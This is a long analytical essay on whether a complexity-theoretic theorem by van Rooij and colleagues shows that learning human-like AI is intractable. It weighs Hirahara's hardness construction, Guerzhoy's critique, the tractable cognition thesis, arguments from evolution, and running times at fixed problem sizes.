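Hirahara's theorem also allows for programs somewhat longer than the size limit. The problem stays NP-hard even if, in the chance case, every program up to n^ε times the limit fails. The exponent ε is 1/(log log n)ᶜ for an unspecified constant c, so the factor n^ε grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For situations of a million bits, with logarithms to base 2, the factor is about 25 if c is 1 and about 2 if c is 2.

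Hirahara's hard sources become easy to fit if much longer programs are allowed. The whole group of participants can always reconstruct the secret, and both the sharing and the locking use only ⊕, so in either case the label is the parity of some fixed set of bits in the example. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination can find a rule that fits such a source. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a short program could do the same.

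A scaled-down version has ten participants, each with one share bit and a 1,000-bit key, which is much shorter than the proof needs. Each example then has 10,010 bits. Gaussian elimination can find a perfect parity rule from about 10,020 examples in roughly a trillion steps, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Writing the rule down takes 10,010 bits, one for each position, to record whether that position counts toward the parity. If three participants are enough to reconstruct the secret, a program of a little over 3,000 bits would also work, but an engineer who can store 10,010 bits doesn't need to find it.

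The same holds for the full construction. Some rule with about one bit for each bit of the situation always predicts perfectly, so Hirahara's cases are hard only when the size limit is lower than the length of a single situation. AI models are far larger than that. Van Rooij and colleagues mention networks with tens of millions of parameters. At 16 bits each, ten million parameters take up 160 million bits, whereas a 10,000-word description of a situation in plain text takes up about half a million bits.

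The theorem still applies to any larger limit K′, but with different sources, because the construction needs longer keys and longer situations to remain hard as the limit rises. The proof does not show that any one source stays hard under higher limits. Engineers who build larger models are usually trying to learn from the same source, human behaviour, with a higher limit, and Hirahara's theorem gives no reason to expect that to fail.

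The older cryptographic results cover programs of any practical size. If one-way functions exist, AI-by-Learning is intractable even with generous size limits. The Ingenia theorem needs a weaker assumption than these results, but it depends on a tight size limit.

Removing the limit while assuming only that NP problems are hard in the worst case would be a major advance. Hirahara shows that raising the permitted factor from n^ε to 1.01n would, under a mild technical condition, rule out Heuristica, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world where NP problems are hard only in the worst case. His present construction can't reach that factor, because a parity rule of n bits would then be within the limit. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima find a related threshold for agnostic learning. They prove that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate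 the length of the shortest adequate program to within a factor of nearly ℓ, where ℓ is a property of the source that they call its advice complexity of sampling.

### What van Rooij and colleagues infer

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of inevitable AGI contradict their theorem. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have an efficient procedure that provably finds the object if it exists, and the theorem shows that nobody can have such a procedure. This is a demanding reading of "inevitable", since people who forecast AGI usually extrapolate from trends and don't claim to have a proof that their method works.

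They also conclude that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity will use an astronomical amount of resources, including samples. But the theorem is about computing time. The proof uses a two-behaviour version, to which the sample bound for consistent hypotheses applies. If programs are limited to one million bits, about 14 million samples are enough to identify one that is 95% accurate, provided a perfect one exists. The difficulty is finding that program among all those within the limit.

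Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems must come either from efficient procedures or from longer procedures that engineers cut short. Since neither kind of procedure solves AI-by-Learning, they conclude, these systems "necessarily fail to solve the intractable learning problem". They therefore call the systems decoys, meaning that they can look human-like but fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They expect rigorous tests to expose this failure.

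The argument that applies the theorem to existing systems is weaker than the theorem itself. A method that fails on some sources does not solve AI-by-Learning, even if it succeeds on others. Van Rooij and colleagues add that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That is compatible with very good performance. One hundred bits can encode about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that is right in 99.9% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁷.

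"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" extends its conclusion from whole minds to single capacities such as language, reasoning, problem-solving and perception. Chess has a fixed board and fixed rules, but people can use language or reason about an unlimited range of situations. The paper therefore argues that modeling any one of these capacities runs into the same intractable problem as modeling the whole mind.

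Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently model each part of cognition and efficiently assemble the parts, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. So even if modeling every part is feasible, assembling the parts is not. The argument is valid, but it doesn't add independent evidence, because it assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole.

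These inferences serve a larger argument about cognitive science. Van Rooij and colleagues coin "makeism" for the belief that building a mind in a computer is possible and would be enough to explain how minds work. Some makeists also think that building one is necessary. If building one is infeasible, makeism cannot succeed, but van Rooij and colleagues think computational theory can still be useful. For example, if a theory of human reasoning implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, researchers can prove this and revise the theory without building anything.

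### The 2026 restatement

*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats the argument for psychologists in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. It presents the 2024 theorem as having shown that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and it doesn't revise the theorem's premises. The 2024 claim was about systems built within the next few decades or so, whereas the new article suggests that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The theorem gives no running time for situations of any particular size, so it doesn't support a comparison with the sun's lifetime.

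The article uses the theorem mainly to warn psychologists against three practices, one of which is replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems. If these systems are decoys, their answers are not evidence about people.

Another is treating a trained system as a theory of how the mind works. Van Rooij and Guest give several reasons against this that don't depend on the theorem. Tide tables predicted the tides accurately long before anyone could explain them, so accurate prediction is not an explanation. A digital and an analogue clock keep the same time, and someone could find correlations between their parts, yet they work in different ways. A system whose internal states correlate with brain activity might likewise work differently from a brain. These objections would remain even if machine learning produced human-level AI.

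The last practice is automating cognitive science itself. Van Rooij and Guest argue that generating theories of cognition is also provably intractable, citing 2021 work by Patricia Rich and colleagues and their own theorem. They conclude that any efficient automatic procedure would produce only decoys instead of theories. In comments published by Radboud University, Guest warned that handing theoretical work to AI could trap researchers in existing theories and leave future scientists with fewer skills.

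## Whether human behaviour is a worst-case learning problem

The Ingenia theorem shows that no efficient method can learn from every source that an efficient program can sample, provided that BPP does not contain all of NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method can learn human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that this conclusion doesn't follow. He first published the critique in November 2024, and it was accepted in 2026 by *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Guerzhoy grants that Hirahara's problem is intractable and that the reduction works for arbitrary sources, but he disputes what the symbol D stands for.

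### Two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D in AI-by-Learning as the source of human situation–behaviour pairs, reflecting the cognition of one person or a finite group. In the proof, however, D comes from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, so it can be any source that an efficient program can sample, such as Hirahara's locked shares and their secret bits. The appendix to the proof, which Guerzhoy quotes, requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution".

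These two meanings lead to different statements. Let M stand for any efficient learning method and H for human behaviour.

- The theorem: for every M there is a source D such that M fails on D. In symbols, ∀M ∃D: M fails on D.
- The claim about people: for every M, M fails on H. In symbols, ∀M: M fails on H.

In the theorem, the source can depend on the method, so different methods can fail on different sources. A small invented case shows how the theorem's statement can be true while the claim about people is false:

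| | Human behaviour | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | learns | fails | learns |
| Method 2 | fails | learns | fails |
| Method 3 | learns | learns | fails |

Every method fails on at least one source, as the theorem requires. For the claim about people to be true, all three methods would have to fail in the first column, but two of them succeed there.

Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues' proof works if D is arbitrary, but that "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples, which theorists have known to be hard since Valiant. The name would fit if D were human behaviour, but Guerzhoy points out that nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem.

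The reduction fails at the step where the solver runs the learning method on samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source. Given Hirahara's locked shares, a method that learns human behaviour well may return a program that is right half the time even when a perfect program exists, and the solver would then wrongly answer "chance". So such a method need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem. Guerzhoy thinks that if such a method exists at all, it probably works on human data and fails on arbitrary sources.

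Taken literally, the claim about people is false under van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions. They grant that some program behaves as people do and fits within the size limit. An algorithm that ignores its samples and prints that program would run quickly and always succeed, although nobody knows how to write it. Likewise, no single secret subset in the parity problem is hard for every algorithm, because for each subset, some algorithm has it built in.

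A hardness proof therefore needs a large class of sources, any of which could be human behaviour as far as the engineer knows, and must show that every efficient method fails on at least one of them. Someone would still have to argue that human behaviour is one of the sources on which the engineer's method fails.

### The same proof applied to photographs

Guerzhoy also tests the argument by applying it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. In the formal problem, photographs replace situations and object categories replace behaviours. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so chance level is 0.1%. The proof uses no facts about people, so every step works as before, but the conclusion becomes that machine learning cannot classify ImageNet photographs in practice.

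But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the same network as an example of how large AI models can be. The argument still fails despite the network's mistakes, because AI-by-Learning only requires a program that does slightly better than chance.

An even easier task, labelling an image "yes" if it is brighter than average and "no" otherwise, leads to the same conclusion. If each image has 100 × 100 grey pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, the total brightness is at most 2.55 million, so a learner that considers only rules of the form "say yes if the total is at least t" has about 2.55 million rules to choose from. By the sample bound for consistent hypotheses, 388 labelled images are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. To find a rule that fits them, the learner adds up the pixel values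 of each image and sets t to the lowest total among the "yes" images. If the proof established that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would establish the same for this task.

This test does not undermine the theorem, which is about arbitrary sources, but it does show that it is a mistake to name one source and treat the theorem as a result about it.

Van Rooij and Guest could answer that classifying photographs is a narrow task. In a footnote to the preprint of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they write that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", but may predict or mimic it on "well-circumscribed tasks". The proof does not include this restriction. Nothing in the formal problem separates domain-general behaviour from narrow tasks, and every instance has a fixed maximum length for situations and a fixed set of behaviours. The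 hard cases are narrow too, since the learner only has to predict one bit from a string.

### Hard problems with easy cases

A problem can be hard in general and easy in a restricted form. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm solves 2-SAT, the version in which each clause contains at most two variables or their negations. An example of a 2-SAT formula is

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c).

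If b is false, the first clause forces a to be true and the second forces b to be true, which is a contradiction. So b must be true. The third clause then forces c to be true, and a can have either value.

The general method picks a variable, tries one value and sets every other variable whose value is then forced. If this leads to a contradiction, it tries the other value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. If there is no contradiction, the method keeps all the values it has set and never has to reconsider them, because every clause that contains one of these variables is now true. A formula with 1,000 variables requires at most 2,000 trials, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments.

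With three variables in a clause, this method no longer works. If a is false in "a or b or c", then b or c must be true, but the clause doesn't determine which. The algorithm has to guess again, and it may later have to undo its guesses.

Satisfiability is hard in general, but the special case of 2-SAT can be solved efficiently. Similarly, human behaviour may not be hard to learn, even if it is one of the sources that the Ingenia theorem covers.

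Anyone can check whether a formula belongs to 2-SAT by looking at its clauses, and such formulas are provably easy to solve. The analogy is limited because nobody has a comparable description of human behaviour. Formulas with exactly three variables per clause also have a regular structure, but deciding whether they are satisfiable is NP-complete. Hirahara's hard sources are highly structured too, since their labels are parities of a fixed set of bits. Guerzhoy's observation that human behaviour is highly structured therefore refutes the idea that it is arbitrary, but doesn't establish that it is easy to learn.

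### Defining human-like behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to prove the claim about people directly, but they would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough for a reduction. Guerzhoy says that without one, nobody could prove that a hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour, though it might be possible to check this empirically.

The current formalisation represents situations and behaviours as strings of bits, and only some behaviours count as human-like in each situation. That description fits human behaviour, but it also fits brightness labels. A useful definition would have to exclude sources that are obviously not human.

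Guerzhoy mentions two types of structure that a learning algorithm could use. One is in the situations people respond to. If these are natural images, for example, they have a hierarchical structure that random pixels lack. The other is in how people respond to a given situation. If chess moves are recorded by their starting and final squares, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs, but the rules allow only 20 moves from the opening position. A source that often produces one of the other 4,076 pairs from that position is not a record of people playing chess. Constraints like these rule out many sources in advance, and a hardness proof would have to use the sources that remain.

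Guerzhoy discusses another possible definition in his taxonomy of sceptical arguments. A system would count as human-level at language if people, including experts testing its knowledge and reasoning, could not distinguish it from a person in any context. He notes that some sceptics would reject this definition. The definition would also be hard to use in a proof, because whether a system meets it depends on what human judges ask and notice.

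### Whether human behaviour is almost arbitrary

A weaker repair is to argue that people do so many different things that human behaviour is almost an arbitrary source. Van Rooij and colleagues lend this some support when they contrast chess with human cognition. A person can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. They describe general intelligence as the ability to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems".

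An unlimited range of situations makes it very hard to list all the relevant ones in advance, but it does not make the relation between situations and behaviours arbitrary. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but one short procedure can add any of them.

People can also follow instructions for almost any algorithm, given enough time and paper. How hard this makes their behaviour to learn depends on whether the learner sees the instructions. Suppose someone is given the word "cat", told to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and writes "dbu". If the record includes the instruction, the learner needs to learn how to follow instructions, which is one skill that applies to many algorithms. If the record contains only "cat" and "dbu", the learner has to work out the rule. Hardness results for learning are about hidden rules, so the ability to follow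 any stated rule doesn't by itself make human behaviour hard to learn.

### Ciphers worked out by hand

Some parts of human behaviour might still be hard to learn, such as the output of a cipher that someone computes by hand with a secret key. Could such cases show that human behaviour as a whole is intractable to learn?

Guerzhoy's extreme example is the one-time pad. The sender writes the message as bits and adds a secret random bit to each one, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the encrypted message is 1101. Each of the other 15 possible pads would have given a different result. Someone who sees the message but not the pad therefore cannot predict the encrypted version, however much computing power they have. Guerzhoy considers this obvious and uninteresting, since anyone can make learning impossible by leaving the necessary information out of the data.

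The one-time pad doesn't meet the conditions of AI-by-Learning. A response counts as human-like if a person might give it in that situation. When the record leaves out the pad, a person might write any of the 16 results, so all of them count as correct. A better example is a clerk who has memorised one secret key and uses it every day with a cipher based on a pseudorandom function. This clerk would be hard to predict if the key never appeared in the data, but other people who don't know the key couldn't predict the clerk either.

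Most people also cannot do long calculations in their heads. They write down intermediate steps, and if the data include those steps, the problem can become much easier to learn. Suppose a clerk follows Hirahara's locking scheme with a 100-bit key. The clerk lists the positions where the key and the random string both have a 1, then records whether the number of positions is odd. Wherever the random string has a 1, this list shows the key's bit. Each example reveals about half of the still-unknown bits, so after 14 examples the chance that any remain hidden is about 0.6%. With only the final answers, Gaussian elimination would need slightly more than 100 examples, and standard gradient training would probably fail.

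Modern ciphers are also easy to break if their intermediate steps are visible. AES-128, a widely used cipher, first adds its 128-bit key to a 128-bit block of the message, bit by bit. Anyone who sees the block and the result of this step can recover the whole key from a single example.

Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. They may mostly use algorithms that are already known, or close variants. If the training data include Python code for these algorithms, learning them is probably tractable. He acknowledges that nobody has written code that generates human-like behaviour in general, or shown that such code is possible. But he expects that code already exists for the known cases where people follow an algorithm complex enough to be hard to invert.

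An argument from hard subsets would therefore have to show that the subset is interesting in its own right and isn't hard only because someone removed useful information. It would also have to show that the subset is large, because the standard in AI-by-Learning is low. In the version with two possible behaviours and a required accuracy of 51%, a learner that can only guess in hard situations but is right 90% of the time in the others meets the standard if just 2.5% of situations are of the easier type. A program could still do slightly better than chance even if a few uncrackable ciphers kept it from predicting human behaviour perfectly.

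### Whether the idealisations give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues treat the difficulty of Ingenia's idealised problem as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI, and call it "a gross underestimation" of the real problem's complexity.

The formal problem sets a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one only if a solution to the real problem would yield a solution to the formal one. An engineer who can learn human behaviour from messy records could probably also learn it from equally informative clean ones. But that engineer has a method for only one source, human behaviour, and the formal problem requires a method for every source that an efficient program can sample. Van Rooij and colleagues consider how clean data make the formal problem easier, but not how the larger range of sources makes it harder.

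If an efficient program can sample human behaviour, a method that worked on every efficiently samplable source would also work on clean human data. Learning human behaviour from clean data is therefore no harder than the general problem, and it could be easy even if the general problem is hard.

Some idealisations may also remove useful information. Ingenia's samples are pairs of a situation and a behaviour, while real collections of text also contain explanations, drafts, textbooks and program code. Real text is messier, but as the cipher examples show, a record of how someone reached an answer can make learning much easier. Ingenia's cleaner data could therefore make the problem harder if it leaves such records out.

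The low standard creates another difficulty when D really is human behaviour. Suppose that behaviours are written responses of 12 characters, stored as 96 bits. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ such strings. Even if people might give a billion different responses in each situation, the chance that a random string is one of them is only about 10⁻²⁰. Now consider a program that always answers "I don't know", which is 12 characters. If a person might say this in 2% of situations, the program beats chance by more than the 1% margin required in the example with 100-bit situations. An engineer could write this program without any training data, and it would not be considered human-like AI.

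Van Rooij and colleagues could require greater accuracy. Their theorem would still hold for arbitrary sources, because a stricter standard only makes the general problem harder. But whether human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard would remain an open question.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of the theorem can point out that D is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to sample from it. Without this condition, learning could fail simply because examples carry no information about unseen cases. In the Ingenia theorem, a short program that predicts the data is also guaranteed to exist. The theorem therefore shows much more than that nobody can learn a completely random function.

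If human thought is an efficient computation and an efficient program can generate the situations people face, human behaviour belongs to the class of sources that the theorem covers. But the brightness labels belong to it too, so membership does not show whether a source is hard to learn.

Earlier work by van Rooij's group on rules of thumb offers a better argument for the defence. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* examines the idea that people have a mental "toolbox" of simple rules, each suited to a particular environment. One such rule is to guess that the more famous competitor will win, which works well where fame and winning are correlated. The paper objects that the existence of a good rule for an environment does not explain how evolution or learning could find it. Researchers can easily match rules to environments they have chosen themselves.

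The same objection applies to AI. Guerzhoy points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function, but this does not show how to find the model or how long the search would take. He acknowledges this, and writes that people may never know which built-in assumptions a learner needs for general intelligence. The structure in human behaviour therefore does not guarantee that AGI is achievable. Whether the search is hard remains an open question, and proving that it is would require more than the Ingenia theorem.

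Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against claims that AGI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that an available method will learn human behaviour, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. If an engineer claimed that a method was guaranteed to work on every efficiently generated source, the theorem would refute that claim, provided the theorem's complexity assumption holds.

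### Replies and other assessments

The preprint of van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* restates the theorem but neither cites Guerzhoy nor answers his objection.

*AI and ML*, a 2024 post to the Humanist Discussion Group, accepts the result. Its writer reported finding no fault in the proof, but admitted to being less comfortable with complexity theory than with other subjects. This is weak evidence for the theorem, and it doesn't conflict with Guerzhoy's critique, because a reader could check every step of the reduction without noticing that the meaning of D has changed.

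*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, uses the name "Optiland" for a situation in which AI and other advances provide most of the practical benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. The name refers to computing in general, not to the Ingenia theorem, but the idea fits Guerzhoy's distinction because efficient methods can succeed on many useful problems even if they fail on problems designed to be hard.

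None of this proves that human behaviour is easy to learn. Guerzhoy states that he has not proved the opposite of van Rooij and colleagues' claim, and that someone might still reduce a known hard problem to learning human behaviour. He regards the success of automatic learning as a contingent fact about the universe. An argument that it must fail for human behaviour therefore needs evidence about people and their environment as well as a theorem about arbitrary sources.

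## What human learning, evolution and finite problem sizes imply

If a computer could simulate a brain efficiently, then no brain can efficiently solve a problem that computers can't solve efficiently. Yet children learn to behave like the people around them within about two decades, and evolution produced the brains that let them do so. Anyone who argues that a hardness theorem prevents engineers from building human-level AI has to explain how human intelligence arose despite the same theorem.

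### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists use complexity theory to rule out some theories of the mind. Marcello Frixione proposed the tractable cognition thesis in 2001, and Iris van Rooij developed it in 2008. The thesis is that people have only the mental capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with the resources they have. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, support it by pointing out that humans are finite, so a process that needs millions of years, or more particles than the universe contains, cannot explain how anyone thinks.

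The strict version of the thesis limits human capacities to problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Van Rooij considered this too strict, because an NP-hard problem can be easy when its inputs have the right structure. For example, the travelling salesperson problem is to find a round trip through a set of cities that is no longer than a given limit. It is NP-hard, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest trip follows the circle. If only a few cities lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy.

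Van Rooij's more lenient version therefore allows running times that grow steeply with some feature of the input, as long as that feature stays small in practice. Suppose a method takes 2ᵏn² steps for n cities, k of them inside the circle. For 1,000 cities, it takes about a billion steps if 10 are inside and about 10³⁶ if 100 are.

NP-hard models are common in theories of vision, reasoning, planning, language and decision-making, and Van de Pol and colleagues would not discard them all. They suggest that if people can do something and a model of it is NP-hard, the model may cover many cases that people never handle, and researchers should look for the restriction it leaves out. The same advice would apply to AI-by-Learning if some efficient process already learned human behaviour.

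### Why approximation is not enough

Many psychologists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which weighs hypotheses by their probability given the evidence. One computation in these models is finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases a patient most likely has given their symptoms. This problem is NP-hard, so Bayesian modellers often say that the brain only approximates the answer.

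Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, answer that approximation is NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, nor one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, whatever value between 0 and 1 the modeller chooses.

Restricting the inputs does help. With 100 yes/no hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. But if the hypotheses form a chain in which each one depends directly only on its neighbours, an algorithm can move along the chain and, for each of the two values of the current hypothesis, keep only the best combination so far. This gives the exact answer in about 400 simple steps. Kwisthout and colleagues think approximate algorithms often work well because researchers run them on inputs that happen to be easy.

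This supports one part of van Rooij and colleagues' case against AGI, that lowering Ingenia's already low standard further would not get around the theorem. But it also suggests that restricting the inputs could get around it, so it matters whether D stands for human behaviour or an arbitrary source.

### Running a mind and finding its program

Van Rooij and colleagues see no conflict between their theorem and the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that human cognition is limited to computations that can be done in a realistic amount of time. The theorem is about how hard it is for Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, to find a program that behaves like a human. People don't have to do this search in order to think, and it can be hard even if every candidate program runs quickly.

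Members of the same group had already applied this idea to cognitive science. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist who has a perfect record of what some system did in various situations. She wants an explanation, meaning a description of a function or algorithm that is consistent with the record and short enough to publish. They prove that for some description languages, no efficient method can always find such an explanation, even if every function in the language is easy to compute. Without a limit on length, the problem is uncomputable for some languages. Accepting explanations that fit only half the data does not make finding one tractable, although checking a proposed explanation is easy.

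The paper illustrates intractability in practice with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n observations. With 100 observations, that is about 10³⁰ steps. With 500, it is about 10¹⁵⁰, while the universe has fewer than 10⁸² atoms. The theorem does not prove that every method needs as many steps as this example.

Rich and colleagues advise researchers to try many different approaches and to distrust any fixed procedure for producing theories. They do not call cognitive science hopeless, since a scientist could find a good explanation by luck and then recognise it. The 2024 paper draws a much stronger conclusion about AI from a similar theorem. But an engineer is in much the same position as Dr. Conjectura, since neither theorem rules out success on a particular source.

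Children seem to learn to behave like humans from a small, messy sample of human behaviour. If their brains compute efficiently, as the tractable cognition thesis implies, then growing up is an efficient way to learn human behaviour from such data. A defender of the theorem can reply that evolution shaped children's brains over hundreds of millions of years, so most of the search may have taken place before birth. That reply leaves open how evolution carried out the search.

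### What evolution had to find

Some theories of cognition hold that people evolved minds whose computations are tractable. One theory is that the mind has an adaptive toolbox of simple rules. Another, massive modularity, is that the mind consists entirely of specialised parts that each use little information. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) asked whether evolution could find such minds efficiently, in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*.

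In their formal version, a mind assigns actions to the situations it perceives, and each action has a value between 0 and 1 in each situation. Evolution has to find a mind of the required type whose actions have a high enough average value. They prove that finding one is NP-hard for both types, and for a third that balances the quality of decisions against the resources used in thinking. They add that this limit applies even though evolution is random and aimless, because mutation and selection are subject to the same limits as other randomised computation.

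Their most surprising result is that a mind that examines every option and picks the best is easy to evolve, because one short program works in every environment. Such a mind would be far too slow to use, but in the theories that make thinking easy, evolution has to do the hard work instead.

Rich and colleagues think the answer is probably something in between, with evolution having prepared minds to work out their own strategies. They also suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that minds can solve, though they acknowledge that this is not yet an explanation. If the world is friendly, the case against AI is weaker, because a world regular enough for brains to evolve and learn in might also be regular enough for machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show why those regularities help only brains.

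### A dilemma for physicalists

Guerzhoy, in his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, uses evolution to challenge physicalists, who believe that the mind is a product of physical processes. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He thinks it is clearly more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, a position that is unusual among theorists but respectable, than to believe in such an event. A sceptic who takes P ≠ NP for granted may therefore be begging the question.

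Evolution on Earth only had to solve one case, which may have been easy. Solving an easy case of an NP-hard problem requires neither luck nor P = NP.

Evolution might also have had enough resources for an exponential search. Suppose that finding a human-like brain takes 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰, and that 10²² new organisms appear on a planet each year. The search would take about 130 million years. A laboratory running a billion trials per second would need about 40 trillion years. If these invented figures were right, evolution would reliably find such a brain by a method too slow for engineers to copy.

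*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, argues that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard it can be to think up algorithms for general reasoning. Commenters replied that evolution had a vast amount of physical computation to work with, and that its success shows only that a solution exists. The poster answered that most of the important steps probably happened in the last few million years, and that human designers need far fewer trials than evolution. For example, people designed engines and computer chips, which evolution never produced in billions of years.

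Evolution also didn't have to solve Ingenia's problem, which is to reproduce human behaviour from samples of it. Human behaviour is simply what evolution produced. Even if evolution produced human minds easily, they could still be hard to reconstruct from their behaviour, just as multiplying two primes is much easier than factoring the product.

The strength of evolution as evidence about AGI therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If an AGI must behave like a human, evolution's success is weak evidence, because evolution never had to match a given pattern of behaviour. The comparison is much closer if an AGI only needs human-level ability, since engineers could then accept any design that works. The Ingenia theorem does not cover this second task, because it requires a program that gives responses humans might give, even though Ingenia may use any method to produce it, including simulated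 evolution.

### If evolution was lucky

Some people accept Guerzhoy's improbable event. An older forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, treats building an AGI as a search for a program that scores highly on a mathematical measure of intelligence. It conjectures that the difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution would have had almost no chance of success on any one planet, but in an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and observers would exist only in the places where it did.

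In the post's hypothetical, the mind consists of an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which appeared by luck. If the hard module needed 1,000 particular bits, a random guess would produce it with probability about 10⁻³⁰¹. Even 10⁴⁰ guesses could be expected to find a module of at most about 133 bits.

This selection effect weakens the argument from evolution. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare that is, so its evolution here doesn't show that it was easy. The timing may provide some evidence. If a very unlikely step happens within a limited period, it is about equally likely to have happened at any point in that period. The post places the step at a chimpanzee-like ancestor, after which natural selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness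 and an understanding of other minds, which suggests an earlier date. The poster was not very confident about the date and later called the post's treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified.

The conjecture rests on analogies with NP-complete problems, not on a proof. Another commenter pointed out that engineers need only a program that is good enough, which may be much easier to find than the best one. Even if the conjecture is true, engineers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search. The post suggests they could study the brain and copy the hard module. The Ingenia theorem doesn't address this route, because Ingenia sees only situations and behaviours.

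### Growth rates and fixed sizes

The poster also conceded that human-level AI could be achievable with available resources even if the difficulty grows exponentially. NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with input size, and it doesn't determine the running time for an input of a particular size.

The table compares an exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps with a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

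| n | Exponential: steps | Time | Polynomial: steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | instant | 10²⁰ | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | instant | 10³⁰ | 32,000 years |
| 5,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1 millisecond | 10³⁷ | 300 billion years |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰ | 40,000 years | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 20,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ years | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

The exponential method is faster until n reaches about 13,750. By then, neither method is usable.

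P ≠ NP does not imply exponential growth. It would be compatible with a method that solves NP-complete problems in n^(log log n) steps, where n is the input size and logarithms are to base 2. For n = 1,000, that is about nine billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The method takes more than n¹⁰ steps only when n exceeds 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

A reduction can weaken the result further, because it may turn a small hard problem into a much larger learning problem. Suppose that deciding whether a formula with v variables is satisfiable takes 2ᵛ steps, and that a reduction turns the formula into a learning problem with situations v⁴ bits long. Situations of 10,000 bits would correspond to formulas with ten variables, which have 1,024 possible assignments. Situations of a million bits would correspond to about 31 variables and two billion assignments. The theorem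 could be true without learning being infeasible at either size.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations". They say that situations of real-world complexity require astronomical resources, but they do not say at what length n this begins. The length cannot be worked out from their definition, because the required margin above chance and probability of success only have to meet their conditions "for sufficiently large n".

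Cryptographers also have to know how hard a problem is at a fixed size. They choose key lengths by estimating how many steps the best known attack needs on typical keys. A similar estimate for human behaviour would require a way to encode real situations and measure their length, and a class of sources narrow enough to be informative about people. It would also need a running time with explicit constants, to compare with the computers that engineers could build. The Ingenia theorem provides none of these. Proving a lower bound of this kind would be even harder than proving P ≠ NP.

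A problem of fixed size can still be too hard to solve in practice. Learning human behaviour could be as infeasible as trying every 128-bit key. But showing this would require an estimate of the computation needed at the relevant size, which NP-hardness alone doesn't provide.

### Matching people without exact solutions

A broader argument is that many useful tasks are NP-hard, so AI will not be able to do them much better than people. The writer Ramez Naam similarly argues that designing better minds probably gets disproportionately harder as the minds improve. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern responds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that practical tasks seldom require an exact answer to the worst case.

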